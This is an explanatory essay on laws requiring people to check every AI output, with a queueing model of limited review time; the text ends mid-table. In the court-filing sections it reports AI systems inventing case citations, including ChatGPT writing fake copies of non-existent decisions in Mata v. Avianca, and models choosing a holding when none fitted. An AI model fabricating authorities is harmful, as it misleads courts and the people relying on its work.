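# Duties to verify every AI output when review time is scarce

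## What it means to check an AI system's output

Human oversight of an automated system means that people monitor the system, judge its outputs and can override or stop it. Much of the law on artificial intelligence (AI) relies on such oversight. Some rules let an organisation decide how closely its staff check a system's outputs, while others require a person to check every output before it takes effect. Under a duty to check everything, each new output takes up reviewers' time, although organisations often buy these systems to save time. Whether such a duty can work when reviewers are short of time, or only leads them to sign off on whatever the system produces, depends a good deal on what counts as checking.

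### A benefits office and the people in it

An imaginary public office decides claims for a social security benefit. An AI system reads each application alongside the office's records and drafts a decision stating whether the claimant qualifies, how much to pay, and why. It drafts 1,000 decisions a day, and each needs approval from one of five officials before it takes effect. This kind of work is ordinary. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, uses an automated benefit assessment as an example in its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), because the result has legal effect and can affect a person's livelihood or ability to rent a home.

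The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines two of the parties in Article 3. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, except for private use. If a software company sold the drafting system to the benefits office, the company is the provider and the office is the deployer. An office that built the system itself and ran it under its own name would be both.

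The five officials are the reviewers. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, calls such people "operators" in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The AI Act uses that word for providers, deployers and other businesses in the supply chain, so "reviewer" is less confusing. The claimant is the person affected, who seldom sees how the draft was produced and, as the EDPS points out, may not know that an automated system was involved.

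An official needs more than an approve button to review an AI system's output effectively. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets four conditions. The reviewer needs causal power, meaning a real ability to change what happens, and epistemic access, meaning the information needed to understand the case. The reviewer also needs self-control, which someone having a seizure lacks, and fitting intentions, which include a willingness to make the effort.

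A reviewer can have formal authority without causal power. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices sorted job seekers with a profiling algorithm. Advisers had the right to override it, but the EDPS recounts that some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so. Time plainly affects epistemic access, though it is not itself one of the four conditions. An official who may open the claimant's file but never has time to do so has only formal access. Htin argues more broadly in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that laws require oversight without securing the capacity for it. The reviewer may then become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that the system's design made likely.

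### The output, the system and the reviewers

Verification means checking one output against evidence independent of the system that produced it. For example, an official verifies the system's draft by recalculating a claimant's income from payslips. Reading the draft's own explanation and finding it sensible does not count as verification, because the explanation came from the same system as any mistake in the draft.

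Validation means checking whether the system as a whole performs well enough for its intended use. Testers usually do this by running it on many cases whose right answers they already know. The EU AI Act uses the term differently. In the Act, "validation data" is for evaluating and tuning a model during training, and "testing data" is for the independent evaluation that confirms its expected performance before sale. Validation, as used here, is closer to the Act's testing.

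Testing a system and verifying its individual outputs are not substitutes for each other. After good test results, the official can expect most drafts to be right but still doesn't know whether the one on the screen is wrong. Verifying that draft may fix one family's payment without revealing that the system misreads seasonal workers' incomes in general, because that pattern shows up only across many cases. The EDPS worries about organisations that put off thorough testing because they assume reviewers will catch any errors.

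The benefits office can also check the reviewing process by finding out whether its five officials catch mistakes. It could track its override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. It could also seed errors by placing drafts it knows are wrong in the queue to see who notices. Airport security does something similar with software that projects fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) adds other measures: the quality of the overrides, how often reviewers escalate cases, reports of near misses, and later analysis of whether reviewers could alter outcomes at all. The paper uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that still look like control after the reviewer has lost the practical ability to judge independently. There is no agreed standard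 for measuring any of this, and the EDPS calls the need for one urgent.

### Before the decision, after it, or on complaint

Checking before action allows an official to correct a mistake before it reaches the claimant. The EDPS regards this as the stage where oversight can matter most. The ICO considers human involvement meaningful only if the person comes in before the organisation applies the decision, while it is still possible to change it. In its view, ad hoc spot checks do not meet this requirement because the decisions nobody looked at had no human involvement. However, checking every draft takes officials' time and makes every claimant wait.

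An office can instead let decisions take effect and check a sample of them afterwards. This takes much less review time, and officials can learn a lot about how the system performs from a well-drawn sample. But it protects individuals less, because a claimant may have gone weeks without money by the time an official finds a wrong refusal, and claimants outside the sample get no help unless someone acts on the pattern of errors found in it. The EDPS accepts sampling as a practical way to handle high volumes, provided the sample covers different groups of people, is larger where risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and the findings are used to change the system.

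The last possibility is to check an output only after someone complains. In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto distinguish human oversight of a running system from human review of complaints. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, uses the second. A platform may remove a post automatically, but qualified staff must be involved once the user contests the removal. Schwemer and Koivisto doubt that review this late can undo the harm of a wrong removal. Complaints also reveal some errors more than others. Claimants underpaid by a benefits office have a reason to complain if they notice, but those it overpays have none, and the office may later demand the money back.

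### How many outputs, and how thoroughly

A blanket duty is a legal duty to check every output, or every output of a named kind, regardless of its individual risk. Under risk-tiered oversight, the amount and kind of checking depend on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. The EU AI Act also defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm. The benefits office in the example works under a blanket duty. Under a risk-tiered rule, it might examine each refusal closely and check only a sample of the routine annual increases.

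A blanket duty and tiered review can overlap. A law that required an official to check every refusal but no awards would roughly sort cases by risk, then impose a blanket duty within one category. Tiering can also fail, because someone or something has to sort the cases, and a dangerous case classed as low-risk gets little or no attention. Letting the AI system sort cases by assessing its own limits is risky. The EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot assess those limits reliably.

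The review load is the number of outputs to review in a period (V) multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs (L). Review capacity (C) is the reviewer time available in that period at the depth the task requires. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on governing AI output, gives the condition for real review as V × L ≤ C.

Checking an output has three steps. The reviewer first identifies what kind of statement it contains, because a fact from the file, an inference about someone's household and a calculation each need a different test. The reviewer then carries out the test and responds to the result, for example by writing a reasoned rejection. Disagreeing takes a benefits official longer than agreeing, because the official can approve an output with a click but has to explain a correction.

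Coverage is the share of outputs that reviewers examine, and depth is how thoroughly they examine each one. Naito observes that when the load exceeds capacity, one or the other must fall. A duty to check every output keeps coverage at 100 per cent, at least in the records, so depth falls unless the office hires more people or lets claims pile up unapproved.

Output can grow faster than the number of people qualified to review it, and in some fields it already does. Researchers who adopted large language models produced between 23.7 and 89.3 per cent more scientific preprints, depending on field and background, according to research that Naito cites. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press attributed the jump to AI-assisted drafting. Hiring more reviewers only delays the overload. In Naito's model,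 if the load grows by 30 per cent a year, a rate assumed for illustration, a one-time doubling of capacity delays it by 2.6 years. The argument concerns fields where anybody may submit as much as they like. Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, where volume follows the caseload. The benefits office is closer to the medical case, since people cannot claim without limit, and its difficulty is that approval has not sped up along with drafting.

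### Agreement, haste and automation bias

Rubber-stamping is approving a result without an examination that could have changed it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a 2026 report on recruitment, describes a tool that grades job applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the greens and rejects the reds after a glance. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated decisions even though a person clicked the button. In a contrasting example, a recruiter reviews every candidate's score and answers, and can also look at CVs, before deciding. That recruiter would not be rubber-stamping even if they agreed with the tool about nearly everyone.

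A high rate of agreement with a system is weak evidence that reviewers are checking its output. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says this may be a sign of trust in the tool, but that it also raises doubts about whether officers were judging for themselves. If a system is right almost every time, careful reviewers will override it about as rarely as colleagues who approve its output unread. The two groups differ only in the cases the system got wrong, which is why deliberately planted errors are so useful for telling them apart.

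Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. Article 14 of the EU AI Act describes it as "automatically relying or over-relying" on that output. People can easily confuse it with lack of time, since both can lead an official to approve a wrong draft. In principle, giving the official enough time would show which one was the cause. An official who was only rushed will now open the payslips and find the mistake, while one with automation bias may see no reason to open them, or may open them and still accept the draft.

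In their 2010 review of experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. They also found that complacency, a related lapse, arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that attention plays a central part in both. A heavy workload can therefore make over-reliance worse, but reducing the workload may not eliminate it. Training may still reduce automation bias without preventing it. The EDPS cites research in which people who encountered the system's failures during training showed less automation bias afterwards.

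Doubts about whether people can monitor machines that usually work predate modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than people do. The half-hour limit comes from studies of near-static displays, so it does not directly apply to officials who read a new draft each time. Bainbridge's remark about logbooks is closer to their situation. Plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

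## Laws that require every output to be checked, and the reasons for them

Like the plant managers with their logbooks, lawmakers who want a person behind every automated output can easily find out whether someone signed off on it, but not whether that person looked at it. Their laws differ mainly in what the person has to do. The person may have to certify that something is true, make the decision personally, confirm a computer's match, or just be involved in some "meaningful" way.

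Lawyers also distinguish between a duty of result and a duty of conduct. A person under a duty of result breaks it if a stated outcome doesn't occur, however careful they were. A person under a duty of conduct must act in a stated way, and complies by doing so even if things turn out badly. A rule that every cited case must exist imposes a duty of result, while a rule that somebody must review the citations imposes a duty of conduct. Anyone with access to a law library can check whether a case exists, but a review usually leaves no evidence beyond the reviewer's word.

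### Certifying a court filing

Large language models sometimes invent court decisions, with plausible names and page numbers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, in June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin records the case in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such incidents.

Florida now has one of the strictest rules. The Florida Supreme Court amended it in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), and since 15 June 2026 everyone who signs a court document, lawyer or not, represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The amended rule does not mention AI, so it applies equally to a citation copied wrongly from a textbook.

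This is close to a pure duty of result. Under the same rule, the signer vouches for the document's grounds only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the court did not attach that qualifier to the citations. A lawyer who checked honestly and still got one wrong has therefore made an inaccurate representation, although judges can choose whether to impose sanctions and must hear the signer first. The court did not define "accurately cited". It could mean only that the name, volume and page match a real decision, or also that the decision supports the lawyer's point, which takes much more work to check.

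On the day it amended the rule, the court also barred Florida's lower courts from imposing their own AI certificates, which had come to vary from court to court. The Seventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Artificial Intelligence Administrative Order*, for example, had required users of generative AI to disclose it and certify that they had "independently verified the accuracy of citations". Under the amended rule, signers instead certify that the citations are correct.

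New York's rule combines a duty to review with a duty to ensure the result. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to the state's court rules from 1 June. Part 161 contains a model rule that individual courts may adopt or ignore. Where a court adopts it, anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper must "carefully review the paper and independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated material. The signature certifies both the review and the result. A judge who finds a fake case can act on it without asking how the review was done, but the absence of fake cases doesn't show that a review took place.

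Many federal judges have issued standing orders on AI, which are a judge's own rules for the cases in that courtroom. One of the first, from Judge Brantley Starr of Texas, made parties certify either that they had drafted nothing with generative AI or that they had verified its output in traditional legal databases. At least 300 judges had adopted comparable orders or local rules by the end of 2025, according to the National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025). The terms vary. Judge José Arteaga of Pennsylvania wants parties to identify the AI-generated passages, name the tools and certify that they have checked all citations, according to Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In as Fake Citations Persist*. Judge Vernon Broderick of New York requires disclosure and a certificate of independent review, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

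Critics doubt that these certificates add anything. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already treats a signature as a certification, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports the filing's legal claims. A lawyer reckless enough to break Rule 11 will hardly stop at a second certificate, as the National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) points out. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, declined to adopt an AI-specific rule for much the same reason. Some orders are also so broad that they cover tools which neither write the final text nor invent things, a complaint in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* Still, more rules are on the way. Texas has proposed making signers represent that their filings contain no fabricated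 citations, quotations or holdings, and the State Bar of California has proposed a duty to verify that authorities exist and are accurate, according to Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*

The American Bar Association (ABA), whose ethics opinions guide state regulators but do not bind them, took a more flexible position in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), under which the amount of independent verification a lawyer owes depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has compared a tool's summaries with a sample of contracts and found them accurate need not necessarily read every other contract in the batch. For anything submitted to a court, however, the ABA expects lawyers to review the output, including citations, and correct its mistakes.

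### Deciding on medical care

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use software to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. That person must decide "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

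SB 1120 requires the clinician to make the decision, not just check somebody else's, but it sets no minimum time for doing so. In practice, deciding and checking can be hard to tell apart. If the insurer's software recommends a decision and the clinician agrees, the record will look the same whether the clinician studied the file or merely clicked, which is the central dispute in litigation against the insurer Cigna. Medical necessity also can't be looked up the way a citation can. Two competent doctors may disagree about a borderline case, so a denial that looks wrong doesn't prove that nobody reviewed it.

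Arizona's legislature tried to define the required review more precisely. Under House Bill 2175 of 2025, an insurer's medical director must individually review a denial based on medical necessity, use independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. This makes rubber-stamping plainly unlawful, but a regulator would still need a way to detect it.

SB 1120's ban covers denials, delays and modifications, which leaves room for software to approve requests, although the sentence reserving determinations to clinicians could be read to cover approvals too. On the narrower reading, the blanket duty to check applies only to decisions that go against the patient. This is sensible because a wrong denial can deprive a patient of treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. It also lets reviewers pick out the cases to check by their outcome, without having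 to predict which are dangerous.

### Confirming a match in passenger data

When people book flights, airlines collect passenger name records (PNR), which include names, itineraries and payment details. Under the EU's 2016 PNR Directive, a national passenger information unit checks these records against police databases and criteria for suspicious travel, to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Article 6(5) requires that any positive match be "individually reviewed by non-automated means" to establish whether the authorities need to act.

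The law requires people to review every match by hand, and they reject most of them. According to the European Commission's 2020 review of the directive, automated processing flagged 0.59 per cent of all passengers in 2019, and the units passed on only 0.11 per cent of all passengers to the competent authorities. Using the Commission's figures, the EU's Court of Justice found in its 2022 ruling in case C-817/19, *Ligue des droits humains*, that at least five out of six people whom the systems identified in 2018 and 2019 were false matches.

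These figures are better evidence of real review than the 95 per cent agreement rate among Spanish police using VioGén. Analysts who reject four matches in five are not simply approving every match. But the rate does not measure how many wrong matches they accepted or how many correct ones they rejected. Some of the work may also be easy, since a match can arise just because two travellers share a name.

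The court filled in what the review must involve. Units need clear, objective criteria by which analysts can judge both whether a match is sound and whether the automated processing discriminates. Analysts must not pass on a match unless the review gives them reasonable suspicion, and the authorities should give the result of the human review preference over the computer's. The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own assessment criteria without human intervention, partly because a person who cannot find out why a program produced a match cannot properly review it. This is epistemic access, one of the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues describe, turned into a limit on the technology. (For some biometric identifications, the EU AI Act requires two people to confirm the match.)

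The duty to check every output is workable largely because it applies only to matches. Nobody reviews the other 99.4 per cent of passengers, including any suspects the system missed.

### Being meaningfully involved

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, is a borderline case. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

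An organisation may rely on an exception to Article 22 and bring in a person only on request, so the article does not impose a general duty to check every output. But an organisation that wants to stay outside Article 22 altogether needs a person involved in every significant decision, which makes the article work much like a blanket duty of conduct. EU data protection authorities have said in guidelines that token involvement does not count.

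The Court of Justice widened the reach of Article 22 of the GDPR in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for how likely a person was to repay, and a bank refused that person a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision and the agency only supplied a number. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Having a bank clerk at the end of the process therefore does not necessarily take the score outside Article 22. That depends on how much influence the clerk had, which courts can establish only from evidence about how the office works.

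Britain loosened the rule in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now automate most decisions with significant effects as long as they inform people, hear their objections and offer human intervention. Tighter limits apply where the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Fewer organisations should now need a person to review every decision before it is made, and some of that review should instead happen after a complaint.

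### Fabricated citations as a test

Court filings offer the best test of whether a duty to check everything can work, because some of the checks have a clear answer. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) matches each kind of mistake to the check it needs. A lookup tool catches cases that don't exist, and a free one from the non-profit Free Law Project can compare all the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection. A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a decision, catches cases that are no longer good law. Somebody has to read a real case carefully to tell whether it supports the point, and only a lawyer who knows the client will notice a subtle concession in an argument.

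Suppose a brief cites 30 cases. Looking them up takes half an hour at one minute each, and reading them takes ten hours at 20 minutes each. If "accurately cited" in the Florida rule means only that the references are correct, almost any lawyer can comply. If it also requires lawyers to read each case, the work may take more hours than a client will pay for. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that lawyers already tell judges they lacked the time to check AI-generated citations. Newer models add to this work because they cite more cases per document, including more obscure ones.

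Software can do some of the reading, but not reliably on the evidence so far. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and added some faulty case summaries written by language models. OpenAI's GPT-5, using search tools, found 84 per cent of the errors overall but only 53 per cent of the wrong page references. Judging by its scores, more than half of its alarms were false. Demir gave models passages from court opinions and asked which of several holdings the cited case stood for, after removing the right answer from some of the lists. Six generative models picked a holding in 38 to 86 per cent of the items with no right answer, when they should have answered that none fitted. These were mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better. Such software could help a lawyer decide what to read first, but finding no errors would not be a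 good enough reason to sign a filing.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026. The number logged each quarter fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

It is unclear whether the new rules reduced the count, because it was already falling when the New York and Florida rules took effect in June. It did fall faster afterwards, by about 14 per cent from the second quarter to the third, compared with 6 per cent the quarter before. But the database covers dozens of countries, and courts issue decisions some time after the filings they concern, so many of the third-quarter cases must involve documents that people signed before the rules applied. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models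 and tools. In the test by Liu and colleagues, however, GPT-5.1 invented or mismatched 6.6 per cent of its citations, compared with 1.2 per cent for the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024. The newest model they tested dates from late 2025, so the finding doesn't rule out an improvement in 2026.

Opponents of certificates have an equally weak case when they point to the rise in fabricated citations between 2023 and 2025. Fabricated citations did multiply while hundreds of judges were issuing orders, but so did the use of AI, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the orders. A convincing study would compare similar courts with and without such rules, and none appears to exist.

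Even a good comparison would fail because the counts are unreliable. Charlotin includes only cases in which a court addressed the matter and, with a few exceptions, found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that readers see only the instances "when someone got caught" and the court reported it. At the start of June 2026, Charlotin had 1,058 American cases, while the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw had marked 889 and 797. A British collection that reached 100 entries in October includes suspected and disputed incidents, and Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, warns that its figures do not establish comparative error rates. The counts can also change for reasons unrelated to lawyers' care, such as judges starting to search for fakes or losing interest in writing about them.

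The number of AI-assisted filings is also unknown, so nobody can calculate a rate. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites research in which AI detectors flagged about 1 per cent of a sample of federal civil complaints in 2023 and 18 per cent in 2026. Researchers at Stanford found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints they examined from Santa Clara County in 2026. But Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged between 10 and 98 per cent of the same complaints, depending on its settings. If AI use is growing while detected fakes decline, the rate of detected fakes per AI-assisted filing is probably falling, but nobody knows by how much.

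The kind of error may be changing too. In 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir took from Charlotin's database, somebody had cited a real authority for a point it does not support. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. These are harder to spot than a case that isn't in any database. A rule that pushed lawyers to run every citation through a lookup tool could therefore reduce the number of detected errors without making their arguments much more accurate. Courts could test this by looking up every citation in a random sample of filings, then reading the cited authorities for a smaller number of those citations.

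### Making the check leave a trace

Some lawyers want to replace the promise to check citations with evidence a court can see. A 2025 article in the National Law Review proposes a "Hyperlink Rule", under which every citation in an electronic filing would link to the authority on a government site or in a reputable legal database. A lawyer who tried to link to an invented case would find no source, and would discover the problem before the judge did. Clerks could open each source with a click. New York's Commercial Division has allowed judges to require such links since 2020, so the idea is at least workable.

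The National Law Review's 2026 article goes further and proposes requiring lawyers to file a copy of every case they cite. The court's filing system would match the copies to the citations and reject any document with a missing copy.

Both proposals turn a duty of conduct into something nearer a duty of result, and they ought to help catch citations to cases that don't exist. But they offer less protection than their supporters suggest. A common error is to pair an invented or wrong case name with the reference for a different, real case. Liu and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania filing in which the reference led to an unrelated New York decision. A link to that decision would still open. Requiring lawyers to file copies can also fail, because when the court in *Mata* asked for the imaginary decisions, the lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had written too. Filing systems would need to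 take the text from a trusted database instead of accepting it from the parties.

The proposed Hyperlink Rule also exempts people who represent themselves, unless a court orders otherwise. The exemption helps those without database subscriptions, but people who represent themselves account for about 60 per cent of the American cases in Charlotin's database. Supporters of hyperlinks concede that neither a link nor a copy shows that anyone has read the case.

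### Four reasons for checking everything

The most appealing reason for a blanket duty is that people affected by a decision are owed individual consideration. An insurer that wrongly refuses a patient treatment can't justify the mistake by pointing to its system's good average record. SB 1120 reflects this idea by forbidding insurers' software to rely solely on data about groups. A sceptic would object that requiring a reviewer doesn't ensure a careful review, since someone with one minute for a file that needs twenty can do little more than sign it. The same patient might do better under a system that decides automatically and gives a full hearing to anyone who asks, which is roughly the British approach. But a right to complain helps only those who realise that something went wrong and have the energy to pursue it, and sick people often don't. This is a good reason to have a person review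 every denial, provided that the insurer employs enough reviewers. It has little bearing on court filings, where checking a citation doesn't involve a judgment about a person.

Blanket duties also avoid relying on a sorting step, which may misclassify a dangerous case and repeat the mistake with every similar one. But checking harmless cases leaves reviewers less time for dangerous ones, so a hurried reviewer may miss the same case that sorting would have missed. Reviewing everything does give reviewers a chance to notice a pattern, but regularly checking a random sample of the cases sorted as low-risk would offer that chance in much less time. The argument for blanket duties is strongest where each check takes almost no time. It would be foolish, for example, to check only the citations that look suspicious, because invented court cases look like real ones and a lookup takes moments.

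A third argument is that a duty to check everything leaves no doubt about who is responsible. Under the Florida rule, the signer is responsible for every citation and cannot blame the software. But the person responsible may not be the one in control. An insurance doctor whose employer sets the queue could easily become Htin's "liability sponge". The argument holds up reasonably well for lawyers in private practice, since they usually choose their own tools and can turn work away. For employees, it supports putting the duty on the organisation that sets the workload, at least alongside the individual. SB 1120 does place its duties on the insurer, though a clinician still signs the denial.

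The fourth argument is that the effort of checking is itself useful, because it should discourage people from filing whatever a chatbot produces. AI has made legal documents very easy to produce. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who sue without a lawyer, raises the possibility that as filing takes less effort, the merit of a case may matter less to people deciding whether to file it. In the study, complaints that looked AI-written had more citations than others, but courts dismissed them more often. If filers don't check their own citations, opposing lawyers, clerks and judges have to do it. A duty to check puts that work back on the filers who create it.

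A duty to check every output limits the volume of filings only if filers actually check. A careless lawyer can give the same signature without the hours of reading that a conscientious one does. Checking can use up the hours that AI saved, as Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes, so the temptation to skip it is considerable. The burden is also heaviest for people who cannot afford a lawyer or a legal database, and their claims may be good. Supporters could respond by requiring checks that leave a trace, such as links, and by giving everyone free tools for checking. That would be fairer, but checking would then take so little effort that it no longer held back the volume of filings, and a court that wanted fewer of them would have to limit them directly.

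## How limited review time changes what gets caught

Unlike a lawyer in private practice, who can turn work away when there is no time to check citations, the benefits office has to accept every claimant and fit the checking into the hours its officials have. A small model shows how limited time affects the number of wrong decisions they catch. The office's figures are invented for illustration, and some of the results change a good deal when the assumptions do.

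### When the work does not fit

The office's system drafts 1,000 decisions a day (V). Suppose an official needs six minutes (L) to check one properly against the claimant's file, and each of the five officials can spend six hours a day on reviews. Checking every decision would take 6,000 minutes a day, and the officials have 1,800 (C), or 30 per cent of the time they need. Full review requires V × L ≤ C, so the office would have to employ 17 officials to check every decision.

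Five officials can't spend six minutes on each of the day's 1,000 drafts, so they must give up coverage, depth or punctuality. They could spend six minutes on each of 300 drafts and leave 700 unread, read all 1,000 for 1.8 minutes each, or give every draft six minutes and let the queue grow by 700 a day. After 20 working days of the last option, 14,000 drafts would be waiting, and a claimant who joined the queue then would wait about 47 working days.

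Delays begin well before the load reaches capacity, because work arrives unevenly. The simplest formula for this is in the University of Bristol's *Simple queueing models* (2012):

mean time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity and arrivals are both measured in items per hour, and the result includes the time spent on the review itself. The formula assumes that one reviewer takes items in order, that items arrive at random, and that review times vary randomly around an average.

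An official who needs six minutes per draft can handle 10 an hour. If eight arrive each hour, a draft spends half an hour in the system on average. If 9.5 arrive, it spends two hours. Arrivals rise by less than a fifth but the delay quadruples, because the official can't bank idle time from quiet periods and has little spare time to clear the backlog from busy ones. If arrivals match or exceed capacity, the queue keeps growing.

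A manager with a long queue has a strong reason to shorten reviews. Cutting them from six minutes to five would raise an official's capacity from 10 to 12 an hour. If 9.5 outputs arrived each hour, the average time from arrival to the end of review would fall from two hours to 24 minutes. People would soon notice the shorter queue, but the extra missed errors might not come to light for months.

### What a minute of review catches

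To compare ways of spending the 1,800 minutes, the model needs a link between time and errors caught. Assume that a review lasting t minutes catches this share of errors:

0.9 × (1 − e^(−t/2))

This formula is an assumption, not a measurement. It implies that a 1.8-minute review catches 53 per cent of errors and a six-minute review catches 86 per cent. It caps the share caught at 90 per cent, however long the review lasts, because some mistakes don't show in the file.

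The shape of the curve comes from the theory of searching for ships and aircraft. Braga (1974), in *An Introduction to Search Theory*, derives it from a searcher who crosses an area along random paths. On each new stretch of path, the searcher has the same chance of finding a target missed so far. But as the search goes on, the target is increasingly likely to have been found already, so each extra minute adds less. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* applies the same idea to human inspectors. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a curve of this shape, also with a ceiling, for people reviewing AI drafts. The curve seems a reasonable description of an official who jumps around a file looking for something wrong. Someone who works through the file systematically should do better, since they don't check the same parts twice.

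Suppose that 20 of the day's 1,000 drafts contain an error. If the officials spend 1.8 minutes on every draft, they catch 10.7 of the 20 on average. If they instead pick 300 drafts at random and spend six minutes on each, those drafts contain six errors on average and the officials catch 5.1. Reading every draft quickly catches about twice as many errors because, on this curve, the first minutes of a review catch the most errors. This supports a blanket duty even when time is short, although the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

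More staff would catch more errors, but each added official would help less than the one before. Ten officials would catch 15.0 errors a day and 17 would catch about 17.1, so even an office that met the capacity condition would miss about three a day.

Improving the drafting system could do more than hiring. If its developers halved the errors to 10 a day, the five officials would miss 4.7 instead of 9.3. The office would need 11 officials to get the same result by hiring. This assumes that reviewers are just as good at spotting errors when errors are rarer, which Naito doubts. Even so, an office that puts all its effort into checking individual drafts, without validating the system, is probably using its money badly.

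Missed errors also create more work later. A claimant who gets too little money complains, an official reopens the file, and the repair takes time away from new drafts. Bartolucci and Vivo's model includes this extra work. For illustration, they assume that a task takes an hour by hand and that reviewing an AI draft takes half an hour, but that 15 per cent of the drafts return with errors that take more than two hours to fix on average. The AI route still uses less time overall, about 51 minutes per task. Yet if one task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a wait of 42 minutes before work starts on an AI-assisted task and only 33 minutes for a manual one, because the occasional long repair delays the tasks behind it. In this example, AI shortens the queue only when the manual team is working at more than about 76 per cent of its capacity.

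Suppose each error the benefits office misses later takes an hour to repair. In a day of 1.8-minute reviews, the officials miss 9.3 errors and so create more than nine hours of future work. That work leaves them less time to review new drafts, so they miss more errors, which also need repair. In the model, review time settles at about one minute per draft, and the officials catch 7.3 errors a day instead of 10.7. The real effect would be smaller if many errors never came back, as when overpaid claimants say nothing, but the office would then be paying the wrong amounts.

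### Giving risky drafts more time

Now suppose the office can flag 200 of the 1,000 drafts as risky, and these contain 12 of the 20 errors. Officials spend six minutes on each flagged draft, which uses 1,200 minutes, and 45 seconds on each of the other 800, which uses the remaining 600. They catch about 10.3 errors in the flagged drafts and 2.3 in the rest. The total before rounding these two figures is about 12.5, compared with 10.7 under equal review.

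That gain is modest, and a bad flag would cause a larger loss. If the flag carried no information, the 200 flagged drafts would contain only four errors, the number expected by chance. The officials would then catch 7.9 errors, nearly three fewer than if they had ignored the flag. This split matches equal review when the flagged fifth of the drafts contains about nine of the 20 errors. A flag that is only slightly better than chance is therefore worse than no flag if officials rely on it this heavily.

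These results depend on how quickly the benefit of each extra minute declines. If officials worked through a fixed checklist in order, they might find errors at a constant rate and catch 90 per cent of them by six minutes. Or they might need two minutes to open the file and find the payslips. They would then catch nothing in a review of under two minutes, and longer reviews would follow the original curve. The table shows how many of the 20 errors officials catch in each case.

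| How time affects the catch | Equal review, 1.8 minutes each | Tiered, flagged drafts hold 12 errors | Tiered, flag carries no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each minute catches less than the one before | 10.7 | 12.5 | 7.9 |
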